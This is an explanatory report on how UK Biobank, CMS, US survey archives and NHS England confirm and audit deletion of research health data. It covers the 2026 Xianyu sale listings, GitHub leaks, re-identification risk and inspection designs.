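| Institutions allowed to download before the change of policy in 2024 | 1,500 |
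| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their agreements ended | 700 |
| Institutions exempt from the 2024 restriction on downloads | 200 |

The first three figures count projects and the last three count institutions. There is no simple way to convert between them, because a large university may have run dozens of projects and one project may involve several universities. The report also does not explain how the three groups of institutions overlap. A single university might belong to all of them if it downloaded data for a project that ended in 2019, never confirmed deletion, and now has an exemption for research on brain scans. (UK Biobank created the exemptions after imaging researchers abroad objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Most run to the end of 2026.) The 700 institutions that have failed to confirm deletion make up nearly half of the 1,500 only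 if all 700 are among them. Even then, some of the 1,500 may have nothing to confirm yet because their projects are still running.

Unlike the 700 institutions, the 1,200 projects were still entitled to their copies in April 2026. UK Biobank will need a confirmation from each institution involved as those projects end.

The 700 institutions may have destroyed their data without confirming it. An investigator may, for example, have wiped the server on time and never returned the form. UK Biobank classes missing confirmations as "out of contract use" because researchers had to confirm and did not, despite reminders. Failing to confirm is a breach, but the word "use" implies more than UK Biobank knows. UK Biobank does not appear to have published an estimate of how many of the 700 still hold data.

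A missing confirmation is also weaker evidence that a recipient kept the data when compliant recipients often fail to confirm. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 recipients, only 5% of those who had deleted everything failed to sign, so a missing signature was a strong warning. Suppose instead that 40% of recipients who deleted everything fail to confirm, along with 60% of those who still have a copy. If 10% of all recipients have a copy, 420 would not confirm, and 60 of them, or about 14%, would still have one. These rates are invented to illustrate the effect. UK Biobank would have learned more from the 700 if it had chased confirmations promptly enough that few compliant recipients remained on the list.

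Surviving copies matter to the volunteers even if nobody misuses the data. About 2,000 volunteers have asked to withdraw fully since joining. UK Biobank notifies data recipients, who must act on these withdrawals even after their agreement ends. But a group that considers its project finished is unlikely to remove one person's records from an old disk, so someone who withdrew in 2023 could still be in a copy downloaded in 2018.

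The committee apologised that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing researchers' use of the data. It also recommended that the organisation accept only minimal risk of failing to ensure deletion, though it recognised that this would take time. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the April sale listings to argue more broadly that custodians should keep overseeing data after granting access, in proportion to the risk. UK Biobank's annual reports provide some continuing oversight, but they stop when an agreement ends, so they no longer covered the 700 institutions.

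### Making access depend on old projects

The committee's sixth recommendation is to remove downloaded datasets from researchers' possession "as far as possible". Under it, UK Biobank would obtain confirmations for completed and terminated projects, audit some of them according to risk, and give current projects incentives to move to the platform. Some of this had already begun by 28 April, when the minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was recontacting all the institutions to confirm that they had deleted their downloads (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026).

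UK Biobank then made deletion a condition of access to its platform, which most recipients want. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), told researchers that when the platform reopened, access would go only to people and institutions that had met all their obligations on training, annual reports and "data deletion for projects that have ended". UK Biobank would write to institutional leads to coordinate the confirmations.

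dbGaP's suspensions are weakened by the fact that a retired investigator has little to lose. UK Biobank's rule addresses this problem because a retired professor's unconfirmed project can keep a whole university off the platform. The professor's former colleagues then have a strong reason to find out what happened to the old server, and they are better placed to do so than anyone at UK Biobank. The rule has much less effect on an institution with no current project and no plans for one.

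It also rewards institutions for returning the form, whether or not they have deleted the data. Suppose a university cannot trace every copy from a project that ended in 2016, because the investigator has died and the students have scattered. If it admits this, all its researchers may remain locked out, even though signing the form would restore their access. UK Biobank forbids institutions from certifying deletion while copies remain, but the lockout gives them a reason to sign anyway. UK Biobank will probably receive many more forms as a result, and each will be weaker evidence of deletion than before unless someone checks a share of them. A UK Biobank help page invites researchers who are unsure whether they need to delete data to submit a request, so that staff can review the case. It would help to formalise this by letting an institution regain access if it declares what it searched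 and what it could not establish, and accepts an inspection.

So far the incentive has been only a promise of future access, because the platform closed to compliant institutions too. UK Biobank shut it on 23 April 2026 and told 28,582 researchers to expect it back in early May, then later planned a phased reopening from September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside experts' assurance that the platform was secure, approval from the government bodies that supply health records, and each institution's compliance. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government approvals, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), the notice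 for a meeting on 16 December, mentions a "staged reopening", so access may be about to resume or may already have started to. As of early December, UK Biobank does not appear to have announced that researchers were back on the platform.

Researchers who return will not be able to take results off the platform at first. UK Biobank plans to introduce manual checks on outgoing files and then, in 2027, automated ones, which should prevent many new copies. But the closure may have allowed researchers to keep some old copies longer, because Collins extended all projects by six months to make up for the disruption. Unless UK Biobank sets a separate date for deleting downloads, the last of the 1,200 projects could keep theirs until October 2027 instead of April.

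### What inspections could establish

On 7 August 2026 UK Biobank announced that it would hire the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body BSI to examine whether institutions had deleted its data. UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026) describes their task as contacting institutions, obtaining "information and evidence", and reporting on the deletion status of projects at about 1,000 institutions. UK Biobank awarded the contracts without competition, citing extreme urgency, and published the award notice on 1 September. The notice does not show how the 1,000 institutions relate to the 700 in the committee's report. UK Biobank does not appear to have published any results by early December.

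Despite its title, the notice does not mention searching computers. If the two firms mostly review documents, they will find out whether institutions can produce the asset registers and internal records they were supposed to keep. That would be a real improvement on ticking an option in a menu, but a copy that the institution has forgotten will not appear in its records.

Suppose inspectors choose 60 of the 700 unconfirmed institutions at random, search each one thoroughly enough to find any copy, and find nothing. If K of the 700 still hold data, the chance of missing all of them is the number of ways to choose 60 institutions from the 700 − K that hold none, divided by the number of ways to choose 60 from all 700. This chance is about 5.3% for K = 32 and about 4.8% for K = 33. The usual convention rules out any K that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the upper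 limit at 95% confidence is 32 institutions, though the true number could be zero. The limit would be higher if inspectors could miss copies.

If an inspection finds a retained copy only half the time when one exists, the limit rises to 66. A common shortcut gives 68 because it ignores that inspectors would not draw the same institution twice. The next table shows the limits for several other designs, again assuming that the inspectors find nothing.

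| Institutions inspected, of 700 | Chance that an inspection finds a copy that is there | Institutions that could still hold data |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | up to 32 |
| 60 | 50% | up to 66 |
| 60 | 10% | up to about 340 |
| 243 | 100% | up to 6 |
| 700 | 50% | up to 4 |
| 700 | 10% | up to 28 |

If a review of paperwork has a 10% chance of exposing a surviving copy, then reviewing all 700 institutions gives a limit of 28, only slightly better than the 32 from thorough searches of 60. Even this overstates the value of the paper review, because the calculation assumes that misses are independent. In practice, the same kinds of copy, such as one on an unlisted laptop, would escape a paper review at every institution.

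The committee recommended a risk-based audit, in which inspectors visit institutions where they expect to find data. They might choose institutions with large downloads, several expired projects or a history of ignoring reminders. This is better than a random sample for finding and removing copies, but the limits in the table no longer apply because those institutions do not represent the rest.

Suppose UK Biobank rates 100 of the 700 institutions as high risk, and inspectors thoroughly search a random 60 of those 100 and find nothing. At the same level of confidence, at most 3 of the high-risk institutions could then still hold data. The inspections set no statistical limit for the other 600. They are reassuring about those institutions only if UK Biobank's judgement of risk is sound, and it has little experience on which to base that judgement. A list of expected offenders may also miss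 a well-run university where one departing student kept a disk. If the inspectors instead found data at 20 of the 60, that would not show that a third of all 700 institutions had kept copies, because the inspectors searched only institutions rated high risk.

UK Biobank could get some of both benefits by reserving part of the effort for a random sample. If it searched 40 of the 100 in the high-risk group and a random 20 of the other 600, and found no copies, the limits would be 5 and 82 respectively. The second limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on UK Biobank's guesses about who is careless. If the random searches found copies, UK Biobank would also learn that its risk ratings were poor.

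Under any of these designs, if 10 of 60 institutions decline an inspection, UK Biobank should report the refusals separately and keep those institutions off the platform in the meantime. It should not simply replace them with 10 that agree, because an institution with something to hide is more likely to decline.

### The government's guidance of July 2026

The UK government published guidance on genetic data on 2 July 2026, a month after the committee's report. According to the summary in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), it covers how government-funded holders of human genomic data should decide who gets access, how approved users should reach the data, and what to consider when applicants are abroad. The summary does not mention copies that researchers have already downloaded. UK Biobank's own committee demanded that those be removed.

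In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, welcomed the guidance. It highlighted secure data environments (the British term for analysis platforms of this kind), controls on international access, and security measures based on the "Five Safes", a widely used checklist for research data that covers the data, the projects, the people, the settings and the outputs. UK Biobank followed the checklist throughout the years when researchers could download its data, and treated a signed agreement with strict security terms as its safe setting. None of the five headings specifically covers the end of a project.

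Moving researchers onto platforms is the right priority for new data, but for data already downloaded, UK Biobank still depends on its contracts, its inspectors and the institutions' wish to regain access.

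## UK Biobank: how surviving copies came to light

UK Biobank learned of the stray copies it has described publicly because people put the data online, not through destruction forms or inspections. Some researchers accidentally posted patient records with their code, and other people offered records for sale in the April 2026 listings.

### Data posted with analysis code

Scientific journals often require authors to publish their analysis code, and many authors do so on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A researcher who keeps the code and a table of patient records in the same folder can easily upload both. Uploading a notebook, a document that saves code together with its output, also publishes any rows of the table that the researcher displayed to check them. Deleting the file later may not help, because GitHub keeps earlier versions that anyone can open.

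UK Biobank first found its data on such a site in 2022 and had the researcher remove it, according to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026). It found more cases as journals encouraged more researchers to share code. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, by Rocher and Morley in the medical journal BMJ, reports that UK Biobank had sent GitHub at least 80 legal takedown notices by early 2026. Luc Rocher, who studies privacy at Oxford, kept tracking the notices. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, posted in late April under the username Cynddl, Rocher counted 110 notices covering 197 code repositories (project folders) belonging to 170 developers.

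More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank, so 170 developers would be less than 1% of them, and by that count Collins's phrase "a small proportion" is fair. But the count excludes any case that a researcher fixed after a private request, as in 2022. Some of the 170 may never have had approval, and may have only copied a repository that someone else had posted.

That last possibility helps explain why UK Biobank used copyright law to protect medical privacy. Its contract with an approved institution lets it order the institution to remove a file, but it has no contract with a stranger who copied the file. It can send a copyright notice to the website hosting the file without knowing who posted it. GitHub's *DMCA takedown* explains that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, protects a site from liability for what its users post if the site follows the law's procedure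 for removing material. Without that protection, a single claim could cost the site up to $150,000. GitHub therefore has a strong reason to remove the file and does not need to decide whether it contains health records.

Copyright is poorly suited to this purpose, though. Rocher observed that the notices often target particular files rather than whole repositories, possibly to support the infringement claim. American copyright does not protect bare facts, and a table of diagnoses is close to being just that, so a user who contested a notice might have an arguable case.

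UK Biobank looks for exposed data every day, according to its guidance on code repositories. Automated tools search GitHub, GitLab, Gitee, Hugging Face, Zenodo and other sites for anything related to UK Biobank. A fast scan checks the full history of each file for patterns such as the ID numbers UK Biobank gives to volunteers' records. A system of AI agents then reads the repository's description, works out what the project does, and examines the spreadsheets, notebooks, genetic files, images and archives to judge whether they expose real participants. The system rates each repository so that staff can start a takedown.

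UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* states that cases "are identified within 24 hours". That figure can cover only the cases UK Biobank finds. A table with the ID numbers removed, in a repository with no mention of UK Biobank, could stay online for years without affecting it. The search tools also cannot search private repositories.

Even a prompt takedown removes only the targeted copy. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee acknowledged that others can copy data from a public repository, with or without UK Biobank's knowledge. It listed Software Heritage, which automatically archives public code, among the places where the problem occurs. A recipient whose data was on GitHub for a week could wipe every machine it owns and still be unable to say that no copy exists.

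The committee did not report how many of the exposed files came from projects that had ended. Researchers on current projects were entitled to hold their downloads, so many of the exposures may have been security failures unrelated to close-out. The committee's plan to remove old downloads would help in either case, because a researcher who no longer has the data cannot upload it by mistake.

### The Guardian's re-identification test

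UK Biobank has consistently described the exposed records as "de-identified", meaning it had removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers. In March 2026 the Guardian tested how much protection this gave. One exposed dataset held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026), a volunteer gave a reporter some personal health information, and the reporter used her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find her hospital records.

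Collins replied that this was "not a failure of our approach", because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He added that anyone else would need specific matching facts from another source, and that in 14 years UK Biobank had seen no evidence that anybody had identified a volunteer against their will. Rocher and Morley rejected this defence, pointing out that individual records in such datasets are often unique, even when the data are incomplete. They also cited the UK regulator's guidance, which treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it with public resources and standard investigative techniques.

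Rocher and Morley have the stronger argument. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but it did not make her record easier to find. A colleague or former spouse could easily know when someone was born and when they had heart surgery, and a rough calculation shows why those two facts can be enough to identify a record. UK Biobank's volunteers were born over about 400 months, so a dataset of 400,000 people has around 1,000 for each month. If one volunteer in 10,000 had the same operation at about the same time, there is a 90% chance that nobody else born in the same month and year as that person matches.

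Collins's point that there was no known case in 14 years is also weak evidence, because someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnoses would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. But one success does not show how often the method would work, since it requires some knowledge of the target and many people have no distinctive operation in their records. By June the committee's position was closer to the critics'. It accepted that a "motivated actor" could re-identify someone, though not easily, and recommended commissioning outside research because hard evidence on the risk was scarce.

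### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace where individuals sell to one another. Over the next three days, staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The vast majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer the records of individual volunteers.

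UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web and had other controls to detect exposed data, but none of these had raised an alert about any of the listings. The committee's independent risk adviser concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might not have known about the sales. The adviser also noted that such exposures are hard to detect with high confidence. A listing on Xianyu contains only a description, and the seller delivers the data by another route, such as a cloud drive, so a tool that scans public files for ID numbers would not detect the sale.

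The committee believes that the people involved altered the data and exported them from the analysis platform as files they had created. The sellers do not seem to have been former recipients who had kept old downloads. UK Biobank had marked its own files on the platform as non-downloadable from August 2024, but researchers could still export files they had created, such as results for a paper. The platform did not check whether those results were actually tables of patients. Its operator looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

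In the House of Commons on 23 April, a minister called the episode "a legitimate download … by a legitimately accredited organisation". Five days later, a peer quoted this in the Lords, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament, and argued that UK Biobank could not blame a few bad apples when its platform had allowed the download. The committee's later account complicates the minister's description, because at two accredited hospitals someone who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

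The listings therefore provide good evidence about how a custodian detects and traces a leak, but little about whether recipients delete data when their projects end. The route out of the platform is also uncertain in at least one case, because the project had run for several years and also held older downloads. In June UK Biobank was reviewing the platform's logs back to mid-2024, which might establish the route, though the committee warned that the logs could be incomplete.

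### Matching a sample to a project

UK Biobank could trace the data because it gives each volunteer a different ID number in each project. The same volunteer might be 2,418,306 in the geneticist's kidney project and 5,903,771 in a study of dementia. UK Biobank also has a permanent internal number for each volunteer, which it never releases. The project numbers contain no information about the person, but UK Biobank can look them up to see which project received them.

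A few rows can be enough to identify the project a copy came from. Suppose that each project has 500,000 ID numbers, drawn at random from the nine million seven-digit numbers. A number in a seller's screenshot then has a one in 18 chance of appearing in any other project. Among 4,000 other projects, about 222 would contain that number by coincidence, about 12 would contain two numbers from the screenshot, and fewer than one on average would contain three. With five numbers, the expected count falls to 0.002. UK Biobank may number its records differently, but each additional number would still reduce the coincidental matches. UK Biobank can also check whether the diagnoses beside each number match that volunteer's real data, which would expose a seller who had invented the table.

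The table below summarises the committee's findings on the three listings and on MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers data analysis and training. A second anonymous researcher reported MUMDATA on 25 April, after the publicity about Xianyu.

| What was on offer | What UK Biobank examined | Where the match led |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 volunteers | Screenshots that the seller sent to staff posing as a buyer | Second Xiangya Hospital |
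| Code for extracting protein measures | A screenshot in the listing | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital |
| The same listing | A copy of the dataset | Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |
| Data that the listing barely described | An extract obtained by the monitoring company | Tongji Hospital |
| MUMDATA's alleged use of participant data | A sample from the informant | No conclusive match |
| MUMDATA's training materials | A screenshot | Soochow University |

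The protein listing shows that correctly matched ID numbers can still point to the wrong project. UK Biobank wrote to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital because the ID numbers in the screenshot belonged to the hospital's project. The hospital's lead investigator contacted the seller, reviewed the dataset and replied that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank analysed a copy, agreed, and traced it to a project led by the hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's ID numbers got into the advertisement.

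The seller may have had data from both projects or copied the picture from somewhere else. MUMDATA's training materials also contained a screenshot of UK Biobank data, so such pictures circulate separately from the datasets. UK Biobank banned Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider when the investigation ends. A temporary suspension was reasonable because someone had let the numbers out, but a permanent ban would be harder to justify on this evidence.

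The ID numbers also seem to identify the project but not which institution within it. The Shanghai hospital had three collaborators, and UK Biobank had to write to all of them. It could give each institution its own set of numbers, but the partners would then struggle to combine their work on the same volunteers.

Someone who understands the system can defeat it by deleting or replacing the numbers. UK Biobank might still recognise the volunteers from their measurements, but many projects will have received the same measurements. A custodian could instead make different tiny changes to each recipient's data, much as developers can fingerprint model weights. These changes would be harder to remove, but they could distort the research.

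### Asking the same institutions to delete the data

After tracing the data, UK Biobank again asked recipients to confirm that they had destroyed it. The lead investigator at Second Xiangya confirmed that the project had deleted everything it held, including its older downloads. An authorised researcher confirmed only that the postgraduate who had offered the data for sale "had been required to delete" it. This researcher may have been the colleague whose account the postgraduate had used. UK Biobank also demanded that Soochow University confirm secure deletion.

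Tongji Hospital gave the most detailed answer. Its lead investigator reported that the hospital had reviewed a full inventory of locally stored data, inspected every storage device the seller had used, and found no other UK Biobank data. This is much better evidence than a ticked box, but the hospital had an interest in the result, and its search could have missed a copy on a private cloud account, the kind of service some of the sellers used for deliveries.

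The committee acknowledged that its account of the incident was "heavily reliant" on what the institutions and lead investigators had told it, with "limited opportunity for independent verification". UK Biobank had hired a Chinese law firm and had support from both governments, but it still could not inspect the hospitals' computers itself.

The committee also believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but this is hard to verify from outside. The monitoring company obtained five datasets linked to listings on the site, of which four were free summary statistics and one contained individual volunteers' records. UK Biobank also obtained the dataset behind the protein listing. At least two sellers could therefore deliver real records, and the committee did not present its evidence that nobody else had received them. Alibaba removed the listings and now searches for new ones by keyword.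 This will not recall data already sent through another service, and it may miss sellers who avoid the keywords.

medConfidential's *Reply to SMC exchange* (2026) goes much further. The campaign group, which works on the privacy of health records, asserts of the health records, questionnaires and genetic summaries that "it has all leaked". The committee's findings do not support a claim that broad, though they cannot rule it out either. An investigation with legal powers might learn more. On 29 April the criminal investigations section of the Information Commissioner's Office contacted UK Biobank about whether a third party had committed an offence under data protection law. Like NIH, the office would probably need cooperation in China.

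### What tracing can and cannot add

Project-specific ID numbers take little effort to assign, and they helped UK Biobank narrow down which projects to question. It began writing to hospitals within three days of the email. Without the numbers, it might have had to question every project that had received the same kinds of data.

The numbers probably also deter some leaks. If an institution expects UK Biobank to trace a leak and ban the institution responsible, it has a good reason to stop staff from sharing passwords. The effect on individuals is weaker. The sellers at Second Xiangya and Tongji had used other people's accounts, so the numbers led first to their colleagues' projects, and UK Biobank banned the institutions. The numbers also can't deter people from keeping data by accident, for example on a forgotten disk.

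UK Biobank can trace a copy of its data only after somebody has exposed it and somebody else has noticed. Suppose that 50 institutions still hold old downloads, that each has a 2% chance of exposing them in a given year, and that UK Biobank notices half of all exposures. It would then expect to discover one copy every two years, and about 60% of years would pass without any discovery. The absence of a traceable leak is therefore very weak evidence that the roughly 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion no longer have the data.

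### Oversight after access is granted

Custodians have traditionally focused mostly on deciding whom to approve. Both of UK Biobank's episodes involved data released to approved projects, so a stricter review of applications might have prevented few of the problems. Inoue similarly calls for combining technical controls, such as audit logs, with institutional responsibility for what happens to the data later. Inoue does not oppose international or commercial research, and wants continuing oversight alongside the review of applications.

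On an analysis platform, a custodian can see who logs in and can inspect files before they leave. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the move to such a platform the most important change, because it dealt with a weakness "built on trust". But the Xianyu data came from the platform, so the move was not enough without a check on outgoing files. The committee estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank plans to automate it. The committee expects either a manual or an automated check to make a repeat impossible. That seems too confident, since someone using a colleague's account could still photograph the screen, although taking half a million records that way would be impractical.

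The custodian has no such view of old downloads. Continuing oversight of these would mean routine work, such as collecting each institution's list of storage locations every year and writing to a new lead investigator as soon as the old one leaves. It would also mean making it easy for people to report what they see. Anonymous researchers supplied the information about both Xianyu and MUMDATA, at no cost to UK Biobank and apparently at some risk to themselves. Yet none of the committee's nine recommendations mentions a protected channel for informants. Such a channel would cost far less than 80 staff and might reveal copies that no scanner can reach.

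UK Biobank also needs researchers to report their own mistakes, but it has given them mixed messages about doing so. In its guidance, it tells anyone who posts data accidentally to get in touch at once so that staff can help, and warns that it may stop the access of those who stay silent. But when announcing plans to reopen the platform, Collins told researchers that posting participant data was a material breach and that "sanctions will be applied". A doctoral student who finds patient records in an old repository might reasonably delete the repository and say nothing. UK Biobank would then not learn of the exposure and could not look for copies others had made. NIH's leniency towards researchers who report themselves promptly is the better model, with the heaviest penalties reserved for concealment and deliberate leaks.

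## Medicare files, survey microdata and NHS records: certificates and audits

Some custodians require more than a ticked box on a form when access ends. The agency that runs Medicare requires a signed certificate naming every file. Two American survey archives between them use notarised affidavits, site visits and a certificate with serial numbers. NHS England audits recipients and publishes the results, so its reports show what auditors can find that a signature would not reveal.

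### How a Medicare agreement ends

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main US public health insurance programmes and lends researchers claims records that can identify patients. ResDAC, the contractor that helps researchers apply, reproduces the agreement in its guide *Instructions for completing the RIF Data Use Agreement (DUA)* (2026). A university can hold the files for one year and then apply for extensions of up to a year at a time. By the expiry date it must destroy the originals, the backups and any derivative files that could identify someone, alone or combined with other information. It must complete the destruction and attest to it within 30 days of expiry.

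The university may keep aggregate results that meet CMS's publication rules, which forbid showing any group of 1 to 10 patients or a percentage that would reveal one. This rule is much easier to apply than dbGaP's. If the geneticist's kidney data had come from CMS, she could keep her results tables after suppressing the small cells, but she would have to destroy any file with a row for each patient.

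The university attests on CMS's *Certificate of Disposition (COD)*. The signatory lists each file exactly as the agreement names it, with its years and a letter code showing whether the university destroyed it, moved it to another approved CMS agreement, or only ever used it on CMS's own systems. CMS rejects general statements that cover all files. Because CMS knows which files it sent, its staff can compare the certificate with the agreement and notice an omission.

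The CMS certificate covers copies and backups in a general statement but has no fields for devices, serial numbers or deletion logs. CMS estimates that completing it takes less than ten minutes, including gathering the information, which leaves even less time for a search than NIH's estimate of an hour. CMS still accepts shredding and pulverising as ways to destroy a device, although current NIST guidance discourages both for most electronic media.

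CMS accepts a certificate signed by either the official who signed the agreement for the university or the person responsible for the security of the computers that store the data. The security lead is the better choice, but CMS does not require that person's signature, so an official who has never seen the server can close the agreement, as is also possible at dbGaP.

### What happens when the certificate is late

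If a university neither closes nor extends an agreement within 30 days of expiry, CMS treats this as a violation and, under its policy guide, will force the agreement to close and the data to be destroyed. In the meantime, the university cannot update or extend its other agreements or sign new ones. ResDAC's *DUA extension and VRDC access renewal reminder* warns researchers that missing an email is not an acceptable excuse. Under an older, more lenient policy, described on CMS's archived page *DUA*, CMS suspended an organisation's other requests when an agreement expired, but not its extensions and closures.

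UK Biobank adopted a similar freeze in 2026, when some confirmations were already years overdue. CMS imposes its freeze after a month, when the people who made the copies have probably not left yet. Otherwise the freeze has the same weaknesses as UK Biobank's rule. CMS can close an agreement on its own, but it cannot erase data from a university's disk.

CMS keeps ownership of the files and of anything derived from them, and the agreement cites possible criminal penalties, including under the federal law on theft of government property. If CMS reasonably believes that someone has misused the data, it can order the university to stop work, investigate internally, and return or destroy the files. Most of these provisions concern misuse and disclosure, and a forgotten disk in a cupboard would give CMS no reason to suspect either.

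A new rule requires universities to destroy that disk earlier. ResDAC's *CMS’ Physical Media Disposition Requirement* (2026) applies only to data that CMS ships after 11 August 2026. Within 90 days of shipment, the university must load the data into an approved computing environment, destroy the disk it came on and return a certificate. Missing the deadline freezes all its agreements. This seems a good idea, because staff have to account for the disk while they still remember where they put it. The first deadlines passed only in November, so it is too early to judge compliance.

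In 2018, GAO's *Electronic Health Information* found that CMS had no programme to check how researchers implemented security. GAO closed its related recommendation in 2020, after CMS introduced self-attestation and audit requirements. Each organisation now completes a yearly questionnaire for every computing environment that holds the data. A contractor reviews the answers and can ask for the written policies behind them, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). CMS's *Supporting Statement* adds that all organisations are subject to routine audits of those environments.

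CMS recommends that researchers use its analysis platform instead of receiving copies of the data. It usually requires companies to use the platform, and it won't ship the largest extracts, such as physicians' claims for more than 20% of Medicare patients. When a project on the platform ends, the signatory certifies that all users have lost access, and CMS can check this in its own account records. Reviewers inspect the results researchers want to export.

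### Affidavits and site visits

ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, requires a more formal statement. Its *Restricted Data Use Agreement* (2018) requires the investigator to destroy all copies by the end of the agreement, normally after 24 months, or within five days of a written request, and then to have an affidavit of destruction notarised. ICPSR still lists an affidavit or a renewal request among researchers' duties when access ends.

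A notary verifies who signed the affidavit but doesn't inspect any disks. Notarization may make a dishonest investigator hesitate, because a false affidavit can have legal consequences, but it does very little to prevent an honest one from forgetting a copy.

ICPSR's agreement has a more useful provision for researchers who change jobs. When an investigator leaves, the agreement ends and the university must destroy its copies, but ICPSR will store the project's files at the investigator's expense and send them on once it has approved the new institution. Researchers who would otherwise lose months of work cleaning and merging data therefore have less reason to take a copy with them.

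Under its *Policies on Terms of Use Violations*, ICPSR can deny a researcher all future access and report them to their university, which could in principle revoke tenure. If someone has violated participants' confidentiality, ICPSR can also report the case to the federal office that protects research subjects, and an investigation there could lead to the suspension of every research grant at the institution. ICPSR seems very unlikely to go that far over an overdue affidavit. A smaller, automatic penalty, like CMS's freeze, is probably a better incentive to finish the paperwork.

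*Restricted data management*, a paper on agreements of this kind, argues that involving an institution may help to enforce consequences against both it and the researcher. However, this causes delays when several universities, perhaps in different countries, have to agree terms.

Add Health, a study that has followed American adolescents into adulthood, recruited participants through schools, which makes them easier to identify than members of a random sample. Its *Agreement for the Use of Restricted-Use Data* (2021) requires the investigator to submit a letter stating that the files have been erased with the program named in the project's security plan. Add Health reserves the right to visit within a year of the contract's end to confirm the destruction.

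Add Health has to schedule its visits at a mutually agreeable time. The advance notice may not seriously weaken the check on destruction, because a researcher who expects a visit has a reason to search the office for leftover copies beforehand. The bigger limitation is that the visitor would look at the "originally approved site", where the contract requires destruction, and a copy on a student's USB stick is probably somewhere else. Add Health does not appear to publish how often it makes these visits.

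In its 2022 licence guide, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, reserves the right to have a security contractor inspect a licensee's site unannounced. Surprise inspections are better than scheduled ones at testing whether researchers lock up the data on an ordinary day, but no better at finding a copy that nobody on the site remembers.

### Add Health's new certificate

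Add Health has since moved responsibility from the investigator to the university's IT department. Add Health's *Restricted-Use Data Hosting Agreements* allows copies only on servers that a professional IT unit manages for the whole institution, not on those run by a laboratory or a small department. The *Restricted-Use Data Hosting Agreement* (2026) requires the institution to confirm destruction on a certificate, but the information required is quite different from that on CMS's certificate.

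| | CMS | Add Health |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days from expiry | 60 days after the agreement ends |
| Data | Every file by name and year | A description and the dates covered |
| Devices | No field | Make, model and serial numbers |
| Backups | Covered by a general statement | Whether one exists, and where |
| Erasure | Approved methods listed in the instructions | Method, tool and how someone verified the result |
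| Witness | No field | Name of any witness to on-site destruction |

The two certificates would complement each other, because CMS could notice if a file was left off the list, and Add Health could notice if a server was left off, provided it had a record of where the university stored the data. Add Health also still asks the question about backups that NIST dropped from its sample certificate in 2025. But the signatory attests only that the information is accurate "to the best of my knowledge", and does not have to attach a log from the erasure tool.

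The agreement also lets an institution keep data that it cannot feasibly or legally destroy, provided it tells Add Health why, continues to protect the data, and uses them only for the purpose that prevents their destruction. A university under a legal hold can therefore report its situation truthfully, which UK Biobank's form does not allow. However, the institution itself decides what is infeasible, and the agreement sets no date for reviewing that decision.

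The hosting agreement stays in force until the last project that depends on it ends, so a university with a steady supply of Add Health researchers might keep its server copy for decades. This is still an improvement if one managed copy replaces a dozen on office computers. Add Health's *Restricted-Use Contract Options* lists only Indiana University and the Johns Hopkins medical school as having signed so far.

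Most other new users will have to work on Add Health's analysis platform. Researchers who want to combine the survey with genetic data from dbGaP are an exception, because they need a Linux server, which the platform cannot provide to outsiders. They have to use one at their own institution, so some copies are hard to avoid.

To renew, researchers with older contracts must attest that they have destroyed their local copies, according to Add Health's *Applying for a Restricted-Use Contract*. For researchers who never renew, and so never make this attestation, Add Health has only the original letter and its right to visit.

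### How NHS England audits recipients

England's audits followed a June 2014 review by Nick Partridge, a non-executive director of the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which then managed the country's hospital data. He examined releases that HSCIC's predecessor had made since 2005. The predecessor's records were so poor that, for two releases, the reviewers could not establish who had received the data, so HSCIC could not have asked the recipients to delete it. Partridge recommended auditing how recipients used, stored and deleted data, and developing ways to give researchers access without sending them copies.

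That August, HSCIC audited Methods Consulting, which held hospital and mental health records (HSCIC, *Data Sharing Agreements Audit*, 2015). HSCIC later became NHS Digital, which merged into NHS England in 2023.

Auditors compare a recipient's conduct with its contract, its data sharing agreement and its own policies. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* describes the process but does not explain how the team chooses whom to audit. A routine audit covers a broad list of areas, including data destruction, while a focused audit covers only a few. When NHS England audited the University of Newcastle in November 2025, destruction was one of two areas in scope.

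The auditors grade each finding:

- An *agreement nonconformity* means that the recipient has broken a term of its contract or agreement, for example by storing data somewhere it did not declare.
- An *organisation nonconformity* means that it has broken its own rules, perhaps by skipping internal audits.
- An *observation* describes a situation that could become a breach if the recipient does nothing.
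- An *opportunity for improvement* is advice.

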